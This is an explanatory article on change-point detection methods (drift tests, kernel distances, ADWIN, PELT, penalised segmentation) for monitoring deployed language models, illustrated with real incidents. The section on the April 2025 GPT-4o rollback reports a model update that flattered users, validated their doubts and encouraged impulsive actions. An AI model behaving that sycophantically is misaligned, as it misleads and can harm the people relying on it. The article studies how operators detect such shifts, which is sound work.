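# Penalised change-point detection and statistical jump models for monitoring deployed AI models

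## What it means to monitor a deployed model for sudden change

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics for finding when a series of measurements starts to behave differently. It grew out of industrial quality control in the middle of the twentieth century. One family of methods adds a fixed penalty for each break in the series and keeps a break only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. Statistical jump models, which researchers developed largely in finance, apply the same kind of penalty to each switch in a series that moves among a few recurring states, such as calm and turbulent markets.

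A deployed large language model's behaviour can shift from one hour to the next because of an edit to its instructions or a server fault, and the people relying on it often get no notice. To monitor the model for sudden change, its operator computes a number from the model's outputs at regular times and checks whether the newest values still come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A time at which that distribution changes is called a change-point, and a period during which it stays roughly the same is called a regime.

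### From replies to a monitored score

The operator has to choose which number to track as the monitored score. A common choice is the refusal rate, the share of replies in an hour that a keyword rule or a second model labels as refusals. Average answer length takes even less computation, since it needs only a count. A grader's rating, in which a person or another model marks each reply for qualities such as accuracy or flattery, comes closer to what users care about. However, an update to the grading model may make the score jump even though the monitored model hasn't changed.

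Before a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some services will return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks. The log probabilities fluctuated around an average even though the prompt stayed the same, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over repeated requests, then takes the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods. Testing once an hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use the text of the replies. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints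 on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI services, returned log probabilities. A shift in them is evidence that the served model changed, but it doesn't show that any user would notice.

Every score is noisy, and the noise sets the scale on which a change counts as large or small. Take a service whose operator scores 1,000 replies an hour and whose refusal rate is normally 4%. The operator expects 40 refusals an hour but will rarely see exactly 40. If each reply is an independent draw, the standard deviation of the hourly rate is

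√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062,

or about 0.62 percentage points. Roughly two hours in three will show a rate between 3.4% and 4.6% with nothing wrong. A rise to 5% is a shift of 1.6 standard deviations and a rise to 6% is a shift of 3.2. Scoring four times as many replies would halve the noise and so double both figures. Measuring changes in standard deviations also puts different scores on one footing, so that a jump in refusals and a jump in answer length become comparable.

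### What makes behaviour change suddenly

The system that users call "the model" has several parts, and any of them can change on its own. The most obvious part is the weights, the numbers learned in training. By May 2025, a year after launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training, and many combined adjustments that staff had tested separately.

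The system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message, is easier to edit and can do as much damage. Two examples from 2025 involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised edit that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. On 7 July, an update to upstream code brought deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Both cases are close to textbook change-points because the change was abrupt and the time of onset is known.

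An edit that passes internal testing can also make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added an instruction to its coding tool Claude Code that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. The company removed the instruction on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

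Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, so the model costs less to run but its outputs change slightly. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a provider might quantise a model without announcing it, or switch to a lighter model at peak traffic. If providers do switch models this way, the score would alternate between the same two regimes every day. A new version of the inference code or different graphics processors can also change the output distribution, even when the weights stay the same.

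The last cause, a change in users, is outside the system. For example, a popular app might start sending its traffic to the model, and the refusal rate would rise because the new users make different requests. Operators can help distinguish this case from the others by repeatedly sending a fixed set of test inputs, called probe prompts. If refusals jump on live traffic but stay flat on the probes, a change in users is the more likely explanation.

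Probes can miss some faults, including one of those in Claude Code. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. A short probe in a fresh session would never run the faulty code. Anthropic reports that its internal usage and evaluations did not reproduce the quality problems at first.

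### A rollback and a routing fault

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

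The score of interest had three change-points in under a week, at the update, the prompt patch and the rollback. The last regime was roughly the same as the first.

OpenAI's offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users were favourable, but its deployment process did not include a sycophancy score. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company launched anyway. OpenAI concluded that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had helped to weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery. A monitor on the thumbs-up rate might well have detected a change-point that Friday, but it would have looked like an improvement.

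The faults in Anthropic's service later that year followed a different pattern. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's status page, describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with its impact growing from 29 August. A separate bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds a third fault and reports that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on 31 August. The degradation had at first looked like normal variation.

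A hypothetical example shows why that is unsurprising. Suppose a misrouted request had an 8% chance of refusal instead of 4%. With 16% of traffic misrouted, the overall rate would rise to 4.64%. That rise is one standard deviation in the running example, and one that size happens by chance several times a day. An operator who scored the 160 misrouted requests separately would see a rise of four percentage points, or 2.6 standard deviations, since the standard deviation for that group is 1.55 points. This rise would be much easier to detect, but the operator would have to split the traffic by server before knowing that servers were the problem, and each extra series can produce its own false alarms.

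### Finished records and live alarms

Both companies could date their changes to the day once they had reviewed what happened. Analysis of a finished record can use the data on both sides of a suspected change-point, and its errors are a wrong date or a wrong number of changes. Live monitoring can use only the data collected so far. The operator must decide each hour whether to act, and can err by raising an alarm when nothing has changed or by raising it late.

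Two quantities measure these failures. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and longer is better. The detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it causes.

Suppose the operator in the running example raises an alarm whenever the hourly refusal rate is more than three standard deviations above 4%, which means 59 or more refusals. If nothing has changed, this happens in about 0.24% of hours, so the average run length is about 420 hours, or two and a half weeks. (The bell-curve approximation would give 740 hours, because it ignores the slightly fatter upper tail of a count of rare events.) If the rate jumps to 8%, the alarm almost always follows within the hour. If it jumps only to 5%, each hour has an 11% chance of triggering the alarm, and the average delay is nine hours. Lowering the threshold to two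 standard deviations cuts that delay to about three hours, but false alarms then come every 39 hours on average. Comparing detection delays therefore means little unless the detectors have the same average run length, since an operator can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms.

All of this assumes that the change is sudden. Gradual drift moves the distribution slowly, so there is no single change-point to estimate. For example, a refusal rate that rises gradually from 4% to 5% over a hundred days moves by about a sixtieth of an hourly standard deviation each day.

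Whether a change looks sudden or gradual depends partly on how often one measures. OpenAI's rollout took about a day, so it appears as a step in daily data and a ramp in hourly data. Several sudden changes can also combine to look gradual. The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 came from three changes with exact dates: the idle-session bug, the length cap, and a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, which was in force from 4 March to 7 April. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and Anthropic describes the combined effect as "broad, inconsistent degradation".

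### The case for treating a model as a process

The arithmetic in the running example assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and is unaffected by earlier draws. Stationarity is a weaker condition, which requires only that the statistical properties of the series do not change over time. Observations in a stationary series can still depend on each other. For example, each hour's refusal rate might resemble the previous hour's while the overall pattern stays the same all year. A refusal rate that rises every evening is not stationary, even if nobody has changed the model.

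Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models inherently violate the i.i.d. assumption and that monitoring should start from that premise. The proposed unit of observation is a completed interaction, consisting of a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a software tool. People adapt to the answers they get, so the next prompt may depend on everything so far. The response is therefore drawn from a distribution conditional on the history, and the whole record is a dependent stochastic process. Each interaction yields a score. The alarm time is the first moment when a detection statistic, calculated from all the scores to date, exceeds a threshold *b*, which the operator sets to control false alarms under a reference regime.

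In the simplest textbook version, the scores follow one distribution before the change and another after it. Xie thinks a change in the conditional distribution of the score given its past is more relevant for language models. For example, if users started to rephrase and resend every request the model refused, refusals would arrive in runs. The system's behaviour would have changed, though the hourly refusal rate might hardly move.

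The article also distinguishes this problem from the one studied in the older literature on concept drift, which mostly concerns changes in a predictor's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. In a deployed language model, the change may equally come from the retrieval system, the tools or the refusal policy. An alarm could lead to an audit, a fallback or the suspension of one feature. It is also a reason to doubt any earlier claim about the model's reliability, because calibration measured before the change may not hold after it.

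This description of the problem seems right, but it comes from a position paper with no experiment. The paper leaves open both the detection statistic and how to set *b* when observations depend on one another. Xie grants that no universal score exists, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that choosing the score may be harder than choosing the alarm rule, since even the best rule available would not have helped a company that wasn't measuring flattery. Dependence also matters in the running example. If refusals come in clusters, the hourly rate will vary by more than 0.62 percentage points, and an alarm designed to ring falsely once in 420 hours will do so more often.

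## How sliding-window drift tests work

The alarm in the running example uses one hour of data at a time, so it takes nine hours on average to catch a rise in refusals from 4% to 5%. A sliding-window drift test pools the most recent observations, which averages out some of the noise, and compares them with a block of earlier data. The test estimates the normal rate from the earlier block, so the operator does not need to know it in advance.

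The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference block from a period when the model was behaving acceptably, for example 1,000 hourly scores.
2. Take the latest *w* observations as the recent block.
3. Compute a distance between the two blocks, a number that is small when they look alike.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Equivalently, raise one if the p-value is low enough, where the p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large when nothing has changed.
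5. When the next observation arrives, add it to the recent block, drop the oldest one and return to step 3.

The reference block can stay fixed or move. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, keep it fixed to detect departures from a model's training data. With a fixed reference, the alarm continues for as long as the new behaviour does. If the reference block follows directly behind the recent one, the alarm stops once both blocks lie past the change, even though the model hasn't returned to its old behaviour. A moving reference also hides gradual drift. If the refusal rate climbs from 4% to 5% over a hundred days, two adjacent 50-hour blocks differ by about 0.02 percentage points, and the noise in that difference is six times as large.

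### What each distance can detect

The simplest distance is the difference between the two blocks' means. It is easy to explain to whoever receives the alarm, but it misses any change that leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose half of a model's answers are 200 tokens long and half are 400. After an update, half are 100 tokens long and half are 500. The mean is 300 both times, so the difference is zero, although every user is getting answers of a different length.

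The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does detect this. Each block has a curve showing the share of its values at or below each possible value, and the distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. In the example, half of the new answers are at most 150 tokens long and none of the old ones are, so the distance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Energy distance works with the gaps between pairs of observations. Write X and X′ for two independent draws from the old distribution and Y and Y′ for two from the new one. *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019) gives the definition:

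energy distance = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where E stands for the average. If the distributions are the same, a mixed pair is on average as far apart as a pair from one side, and the terms cancel. They cancel only in that case. For the answer lengths, the three averages are 200, 100 and 200 tokens, which gives 400 − 100 − 200 = 100.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the gap between two observations with a kernel, a function *k* that measures how similar they are. Its square is

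MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. With a bandwidth of 100 tokens, MMD² in the example is 0.45. With a bandwidth of 10,000 tokens, it is less than one ten-millionth, because the kernel is close to 1 for every pair of answers and MMD² then depends on little except the difference in means. Cobb and colleagues follow the common rule of setting σ to the median distance between pairs of reference observations.

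*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel, and finds that other kernels from the same family can give more powerful tests. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) points out that a kernel needs only some measure of similarity, so MMD can also be used on non-numeric data such as strings or graphs. An operator could therefore compare the model's replies directly, instead of comparing scores computed from them.

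The choice among the four distances doesn't help with refusals. Each reply either is a refusal or isn't, so the refusal rate describes the whole distribution, and all four distances depend only on the difference between two rates. The choice does matter for answer lengths, ratings and text. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off for such data. A narrow measure quickly detects the shift its designer expected but may miss others, while a broad one covers more kinds of shift but is less sensitive to each.

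### The permutation test

Whether an energy distance of 100 is large depends on how large the distance tends to be when nothing has changed. A permutation test estimates this from the data alone. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) describes the test for MMD. The test pools the two blocks, shuffles them, splits the pool into two new blocks of the original sizes and recomputes the distance. Repeating this many times gives a collection of distances between blocks that differ only by chance. The original distance is added to the collection, and the p-value is the share of distances in it that are at least as large as the original.

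Suppose the refusal rate was 3.8%, 4.0% and 4.1% in three reference hours and 4.6%, 4.9% and 5.2% in the three latest. There are 20 ways to divide six numbers into two labelled groups of three. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give a difference in means this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. That is the minimum with three hours on each side, so even groups that don't overlap, like these, can't reach the customary 5% level. With four hours on each side the minimum is 2/70, or 2.9%.

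Larger blocks have too many possible divisions to list, so the test uses a random sample of them. A worked example in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares two blocks of 70 points each. The 140 points can be divided in about 10⁴¹ ways, and the example uses 2,000 random shuffles.

The test relies on the fact that, if nothing has changed, every assignment of the labels "reference" and "recent" to the observations was equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability, and independent draws from one distribution have it. Given exchangeability, a test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm at any sample size, and random shuffles preserve this guarantee, according to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024). Hourly scores that depend on one another are not generally exchangeable, and without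 exchangeability the guarantee does not hold.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the operator has to repeat the shuffling at every step. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a version that runs hundreds of times faster but has less power to detect a real difference, by a factor of about √2.

The approach is attractive because the operator does not have to specify the shape of the distribution, the size of the shift or the number of regimes. With a suitable kernel, the MMD test will detect any fixed difference between two distributions given large enough blocks, but the required size can be demanding. Cobb and colleagues scored detectors by how much sooner an alarm comes after a change than it would by chance, with 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. Their MMD detector scored 0.95 when the mean of a 20-dimensional Gaussian moved, but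 0.56 when points spread evenly over a square stopped falling in the middle, which left the mean unchanged.

### How window length limits what a test can find

The effect of window length is easiest to work out for the moving sum, which tests for a change in the mean. We rescale the scores so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) defines the statistic as the absolute value of the sum of the last *w* scores, divided by √w. Dividing by √w keeps the standard deviation of the scaled sum at 1 for any window length.

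Now let the mean shift by Δ standard deviations. Once the window contains only observations from after the change, the sum averages wΔ, so the signed statistic averages wΔ/√w = Δ√w. While the window is still filling, *k* observations after the change, the average is kΔ/√w. Suppose the alarm threshold is 4:

| Window (hours) | Average statistic, full window, Δ = 1 | Hours to reach 4, Δ = 1 | Average statistic, full window, Δ = 0.2 | Hours to reach 4, Δ = 0.2 |
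|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 16 | 0.8 | never |
| 50 | 7.1 | 29 | 1.4 | never |
| 400 | 20.0 | 80 | 4.0 | 400 |

In the running example, a shift of 1 is a rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 4.62%, and a shift of 0.2 is a rise to 4.12%. A 50-hour window easily detects the larger rise but rarely detects the smaller one. Lengthening the window to 400 hours makes the smaller rise detectable but nearly triples the time it takes to detect the larger one. The shortest window whose average statistic reaches 4 is 16/Δ² hours, so halving the shift quadruples the window needed, and the operator has to choose *w* before knowing Δ.

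Simulations by Romano and colleagues agree with this arithmetic. They generated 2,000 independent Gaussian observations with a shift halfway through and ran a moving sum with a window of 50. It detected a shift of 1 quickly but failed to detect a shift of 0.2 in the thousand observations that followed. In a third simulation, they put 8,000 more observations before a shift of 1. The moving sum did as well as before because it drops old data, while a sum over the whole record did badly because the long history diluted the new data.

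"Never" in the table means that the average value of the statistic never reaches the threshold, though noise will eventually push the statistic above it. With a window of 50 and a shift of 0.2, the average is 2.6 below the threshold, so noise has to make up the difference. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2019), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables*, simulated how long a moving sum of Gaussian noise takes to cross various thresholds. Interpolating between their results gives a wait of roughly 1,700 hours, or ten weeks.

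Their figures also show that pooling hours can detect a shift sooner when the window suits it. A 10-hour window with a threshold of 2.5 has an average run length of 396 hours, close to the single-hour alarm's 420. If the refusal rate rises to 5%, the average statistic crosses the threshold in the fifth hour, while the single-hour alarm takes nine hours on average to detect the change.

The calculations so far assume that the normal mean is known. If it is estimated from a reference block as long as the recent one, noise in the reference reduces the average statistic to Δ√(w/2). With 50 hours in each block, a shift of 1 then gives an average of 5.0, while a shift of 0.2 needs 800 hours in each block to reach 4. A longer reference block recovers most of the loss. With 1,000 reference hours and 50 recent ones, a shift of 1 gives an average of 6.9.

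### Why one change sets off many alarms

Two 50-hour windows that end an hour apart share 49 of their 50 observations. For independent scores, Noonan and Zhigljavsky give the correlation between windows of length L that lie k steps apart as 1 − k/L, which is 0.98 here. If one window crosses the threshold, the next probably will too, so a single change produces a run of alarms.

An operator who wants a list of changes has to reduce each stretch above the threshold to one date. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) explains how to do this for a finished record, using adjacent blocks of equal length on either side of each candidate time. Without noise, the statistic would stay above the threshold for one unbroken stretch and peak at the change, so the operator could date the change to the peak. With noise, the statistic can dip below the threshold and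 rise again, and in the paper's simulated example a single change produces two separate stretches. The usual remedy is to merge stretches whose gap is shorter than some fraction of the block length, but the operator then has to choose that fraction as well.

Merging fails when the changes are close together. In another of their examples, two changes less than one block length apart produce a single stretch, and the estimated date falls about halfway between them. The theory behind the method requires changes to be more than two block lengths apart. In the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, the prompt patch and the start of the rollback were less than a day apart, so 50-hour blocks would not have met that condition. Shorter blocks would separate the two events but be less sensitive to small shifts. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz also simulate a record with a small change followed by two larger ones 50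 observations apart. A long block cannot separate the later pair, and a short block misses the first change.

### Why a single-test p-value misleads

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, but a monitor runs it every hour, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) drew 100 independent values from a standard normal distribution and tested whether the mean was zero, first on the first 20 values, then on the first 21, and so on up to 100. Although the true mean was always zero, at least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm in 23% of 10,000 simulations. If the tests had been independent, the figure would have been 98.4%.

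Overlap thus makes false alarms less frequent than the number of tests suggests, but it also makes them cluster. The simulated records averaged 4.1 false rejections each. Only 23% of records had any, and those averaged about 18. An operator might take 18 rejections as strong confirmation of drift, even though most of those tests used nearly the same data.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky's results for fixed windows allow a comparison of false-alarm rates between overlapping and independent windows. One Gaussian moving sum has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 2, so if windows were independent, a false alarm would come every 44 hours on average. With overlapping 50-hour windows, it comes every 472 hours, or about 20 days. At a threshold of 3, the average is 5,085 hours for overlapping windows and 741 for independent ones. At 3.5, the average for overlapping windows is 24,131 hours, nearly three years. The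 operator has to set the threshold from the behaviour of the whole sequence of tests, because the p-value of a single test gives neither the chance of a false alarm over a month nor the time between false alarms.

Cobb and colleagues set the threshold by simulation. They repeatedly set aside part of the reference data as an artificial stream in which nothing changes and run the detector over it. At each step, they set the threshold so that a chosen fraction of the runs still without an alarm raise one. The threshold varies at first, because a run that passes one test is more likely to pass the next, and settles once every point in the initial window has been replaced. With a reference set of 1,000 and a window of 25, the average run lengths came within about 1% of their targets, while two earlier detectors typically missed by 15% to 25%.

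They also tried the method on tissue scans from hospitals. The detector averaged 4,949 scans between false alarms, against a target of 5,000. When the scans began to come from a hospital outside the reference data, it raised an alarm after 53 scans on average. The calibration assumes independent observations, which is easier to defend for shuffled scans than for consecutive hours of chatbot traffic.

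### Letting the data set the window length

A fixed window is the simplest version of the method, but not the best. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced ADWIN in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. Its window grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they change, so the operator doesn't have to guess a time scale.

At each step, ADWIN considers the ways of cutting its current window into an older and a newer part. If the two means differ by more than a limit ε for some cut, it drops the oldest observations until no cut shows such a difference. For scores between 0 and 1, the version for practical use sets

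ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′).

Here σ² is the variance in the window, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. The operator chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm. δ′ is δ divided by the number of observations in the window, to allow for the many cuts considered. Longer parts make m larger and ε smaller, so a shift too small to detect today may become detectable as more data arrive.

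With each reply as one observation and δ = 0.01, ADWIN's limit is about 0.58 percentage points when 1,000 hours of refusals at the usual 4% are followed by 50 hours at a higher rate. A 50-hour moving sum with a known mean and a threshold of 4 needs a difference of only 0.35 points. ADWIN is less sensitive here because its limit has to cover every cut. But with about 2,100 hours on each side of the change, it can detect the shift of 0.2 standard deviations that the 50-hour window misses. If the rate jumps to 8% instead, the difference across the cut near the jump exceeds the limit within a few hours, with the same settings.

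The false-alarm guarantee is an upper bound. Cobb and colleagues object to such bounds in general because nobody knows how tight they are. A detector may raise false alarms orders of magnitude less often than its setting allows, which makes it less sensitive than the operator would like. An operator can measure ADWIN's actual average run length by running it on data with no change.

ADWIN compares means, so it would miss the update that moved answer lengths from 200 and 400 tokens to 100 and 500. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection*, Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022) use MMD, which is sensitive to any difference between distributions, with windows of exponentially increasing size. The method's memory use grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. Other methods search all window lengths at once for a shift in the mean.

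## How a penalty per change selects change-points

A sliding-window test compares two blocks at a time, so the size of change it can find depends on the length of the blocks. Penalised segmentation fits the whole record at once. It divides the record into segments, fits a separate level to each, and keeps the division with the lowest total of misfit plus a penalty for each change-point. The operator sets this penalty instead of a window length, and one record can contain both very short and very long segments.

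### The penalised objective

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the hourly scores, and let C(s+1..t) be the misfit when a single level has to describe hours s+1 to t. For a change in the mean, the misfit is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average. The method minimises

(sum of C over all segments) + β × (number of change-points).

Without the second term, the best division would make every hour its own segment, with no misfit, while a very large β leaves the whole record as one segment. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) treats the cost C, the penalty and the search for the minimum as three separate choices, so an operator can change one and keep the others.

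A short calculation shows how much evidence a given β demands. Rescale the scores so that their standard deviation is 1, and suppose that *a* hours at one level are followed by *h* hours at a level Δ higher. Leaving noise aside, splitting the record at the change reduces the squared error by

Δ² × ah/(a + h).

If 50 normal hours are followed by h hours at a level 2 standard deviations higher, which in the running example is a rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 5.24%, the reduction is 4 × 50h/(50 + h). A common default penalty is β = 2 log n, using the natural logarithm. After two hours at the new level, the reduction is 7.7 and the penalty is 7.9, so the best fit still has no change-point. After three hours, the reduction is 11.3 and the penalty is 7.9, so the best fit has a change-point at the right hour.

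Real scores are noisy, so the number of hours needed varies. At the true split, the reduction exceeds the penalty with a probability of just under one half after two hours and about 70% after three.

The same formula applies to smaller shifts. A shift of 1 standard deviation takes ten hours to justify a change-point. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations can never justify one if only 50 normal hours precede it, because the reduction cannot exceed 0.04 × 50 = 2. With 1,000 normal hours before it, the same shift takes about 580 hours. One penalty works for all these cases because the search considers segments of every length.

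### Finding the best segmentation

A record of n hours can be divided in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. For one week of hourly scores, that is about 10⁵⁰, far too many to try. The optimal partitioning method finds the best division by solving the problem for the first hour, then for the first two hours, and so on.

Let F(t) be the lowest penalised cost for the first t hours. The last segment of the best division must start somewhere, say just after hour s. The cost is then the misfit of that last segment, plus β for the change-point at s, plus the cost of dividing the first s hours. That earlier part should itself be divided in the best possible way, since nothing after hour s affects its cost, and F(s) is already known. Trying every s gives

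F(t) = min over s < t of [F(s) + C(s+1..t) + β].

Setting F(0) = −β cancels the penalty for the first segment, which doesn't begin with a change. The algorithm records the best s at each step, then recovers the change-points by working backwards from the end of the data.

Four hours with scores 0, 0, 4 and 4 are enough to show the steps. With β = 5, the bracketed quantity is:

| Hours so far (t) | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | F(t) |
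|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | | | 0 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 13 | 5 | | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the last row the minimum is at s = 2, so the last segment starts after hour 2. In the row for hour 2 the minimum is at s = 0, so there is no earlier change. A week of hourly scores needs a table of 14,196 entries, which a computer fills almost instantly, but the number of entries grows with the square of the record's length.

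### When pruning makes the search fast

Many of these entries are unnecessary. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2012) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, permanently drops a candidate s as soon as

F(s) + C(s+1..t) ≥ F(t).

This is because adding a change-point never increases the squared error. If the condition holds at hour t, then for any later hour T, a last segment from s to T has at least as much squared error as two segments that meet at t. By the condition, the best division of the first t hours has a total no higher than the route through s. Making t the last change-point is therefore at least as good as making s the last change-point, whatever the later data are. In the small example, the rule drops s = 1 at hour 2 and s = 0 at hour 3, so PELT finds the exact minimum without computing the entries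 13, 16 and 15.7.

Pruning tends to remove candidates from before a real change, because a segment that spans the change fits badly. Each step then searches roughly the current regime instead of the entire history. Killick and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, expected computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the record. The main conditions are that the number of changes grows in proportion to the length, that very long segments are rare enough, and that the changes improve the fit by more than their penalties on average. If nothing changes, there may be little to prune, and in the worst case the time grows with the square of the length.

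Unfortunately for monitoring, PELT is slowest when the model is stable. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz timed it on 10,000 points. It took 14 milliseconds when the mean changed every ten points and 229 milliseconds when the mean never changed. For a score recorded hourly, 10,000 points cover about 14 months, so a quarter of a second is no obstacle. The running time could matter to an operator who treats every reply as an observation.

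A different kind of pruning copes better with stable records. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, keep track of the best cost for each possible value θ of the current level. When a new score arrives, there are two options at each θ: the current segment continues, or a new segment begins at a cost of β. In symbols,

Qₜ(θ) = min{Qₜ₋₁(θ), Qₜ₋₁ + β} + loss(yₜ, θ),

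where Qₜ₋₁ without an argument is the lowest value over all levels. For squared error each Qₜ is a patchwork of parabolas, and the algorithm stores only the pieces that are lowest somewhere. With a variant of squared error, a million points without a change took about 4 seconds on a laptop. PELT took about 40 seconds for a tenth as many.

### What a greedy search misses

Binary segmentation, an older and often faster method, looks for the single best split of the whole record. If that split reduces the misfit by more than β, the method keeps the split and repeats the search on each side; otherwise it stops.

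Binary segmentation can fail when a score rises and then returns to normal, as one would expect after a bad update and a rollback. Suppose a refusal rate is 2 standard deviations too high for ten hours in the middle of a 100-hour record. Separating out those ten hours takes two change-points, which together reduce the squared error by 36 and add a penalty of 18.4. But the best single split reduces the squared error by only 3.3, less than the penalty of 9.2 for one change-point. Binary segmentation therefore stops without finding either change, while optimal partitioning and PELT find both.

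The difference also appears in real data. Killick and colleagues analysed hourly wave heights from a North Atlantic buoy between 2005 and 2012, looking for changes in volatility between stormy winters and calm summers. PELT found 17 change-points, while binary segmentation found 6 and missed every transition between 2008 and 2012.

### Why the latest hours are the least reliable

A single outlying score can also look like a change. Suppose one hour's score in the middle of a stable regime is z standard deviations from the rest. Giving it its own segment reduces the squared error by about z² but adds two change-points, one on each side. In a 53-hour record, two penalties total 15.9, so the score has to be about 4 standard deviations away to get its own segment. Gaussian noise produces a value that extreme about once in 16,000 hours.

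If the same score is the latest observation, it needs only one change-point, because nothing comes after it. The penalty is then 7.9, so a deviation of about 2.8 standard deviations is enough to add the change-point. Gaussian noise alone produces a deviation that large roughly once in 200 hours.

The next hour usually shows whether the change-point will last. If that hour is normal, a change-point can remain in two ways. Isolating the outlier takes two penalties, so z² must exceed 2β. Putting both hours into one new segment reduces the squared error by z²/2 and adds a penalty of β, so z² must again exceed 2β. An outlier between 2.8 and 4 standard deviations therefore creates a change-point that disappears an hour later. An operator who acts on the newest change-point as soon as it appears relies on the part of the segmentation most likely to be revised. Waiting one more hour removes these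 false changes but delays every real alarm by an hour.

### Losses that limit an outlier's influence

Squared error makes the problem worse because the loss grows quickly with distance. Fearnhead and Rigaill illustrate this with measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole. The readings shift when the probe enters a new layer of rock, but the probe also sometimes malfunctions and gives very low values. With squared error, the segmentation contains many false changes at the malfunctions. Most earlier analyses of the data removed the outliers by hand, which is not possible for an operator who needs an answer within the hour.

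One remedy is a loss that grows more slowly than squared error. The Huber loss equals squared error up to a distance K and rises linearly beyond it. With the same penalty as before and K at 1.345 standard deviations, a standard choice, an outlier inside a segment must reach about 6.6 standard deviations, instead of 4, to get its own segment. But Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that if the loss has no upper limit, a sufficiently extreme outlier will still justify two change-points.

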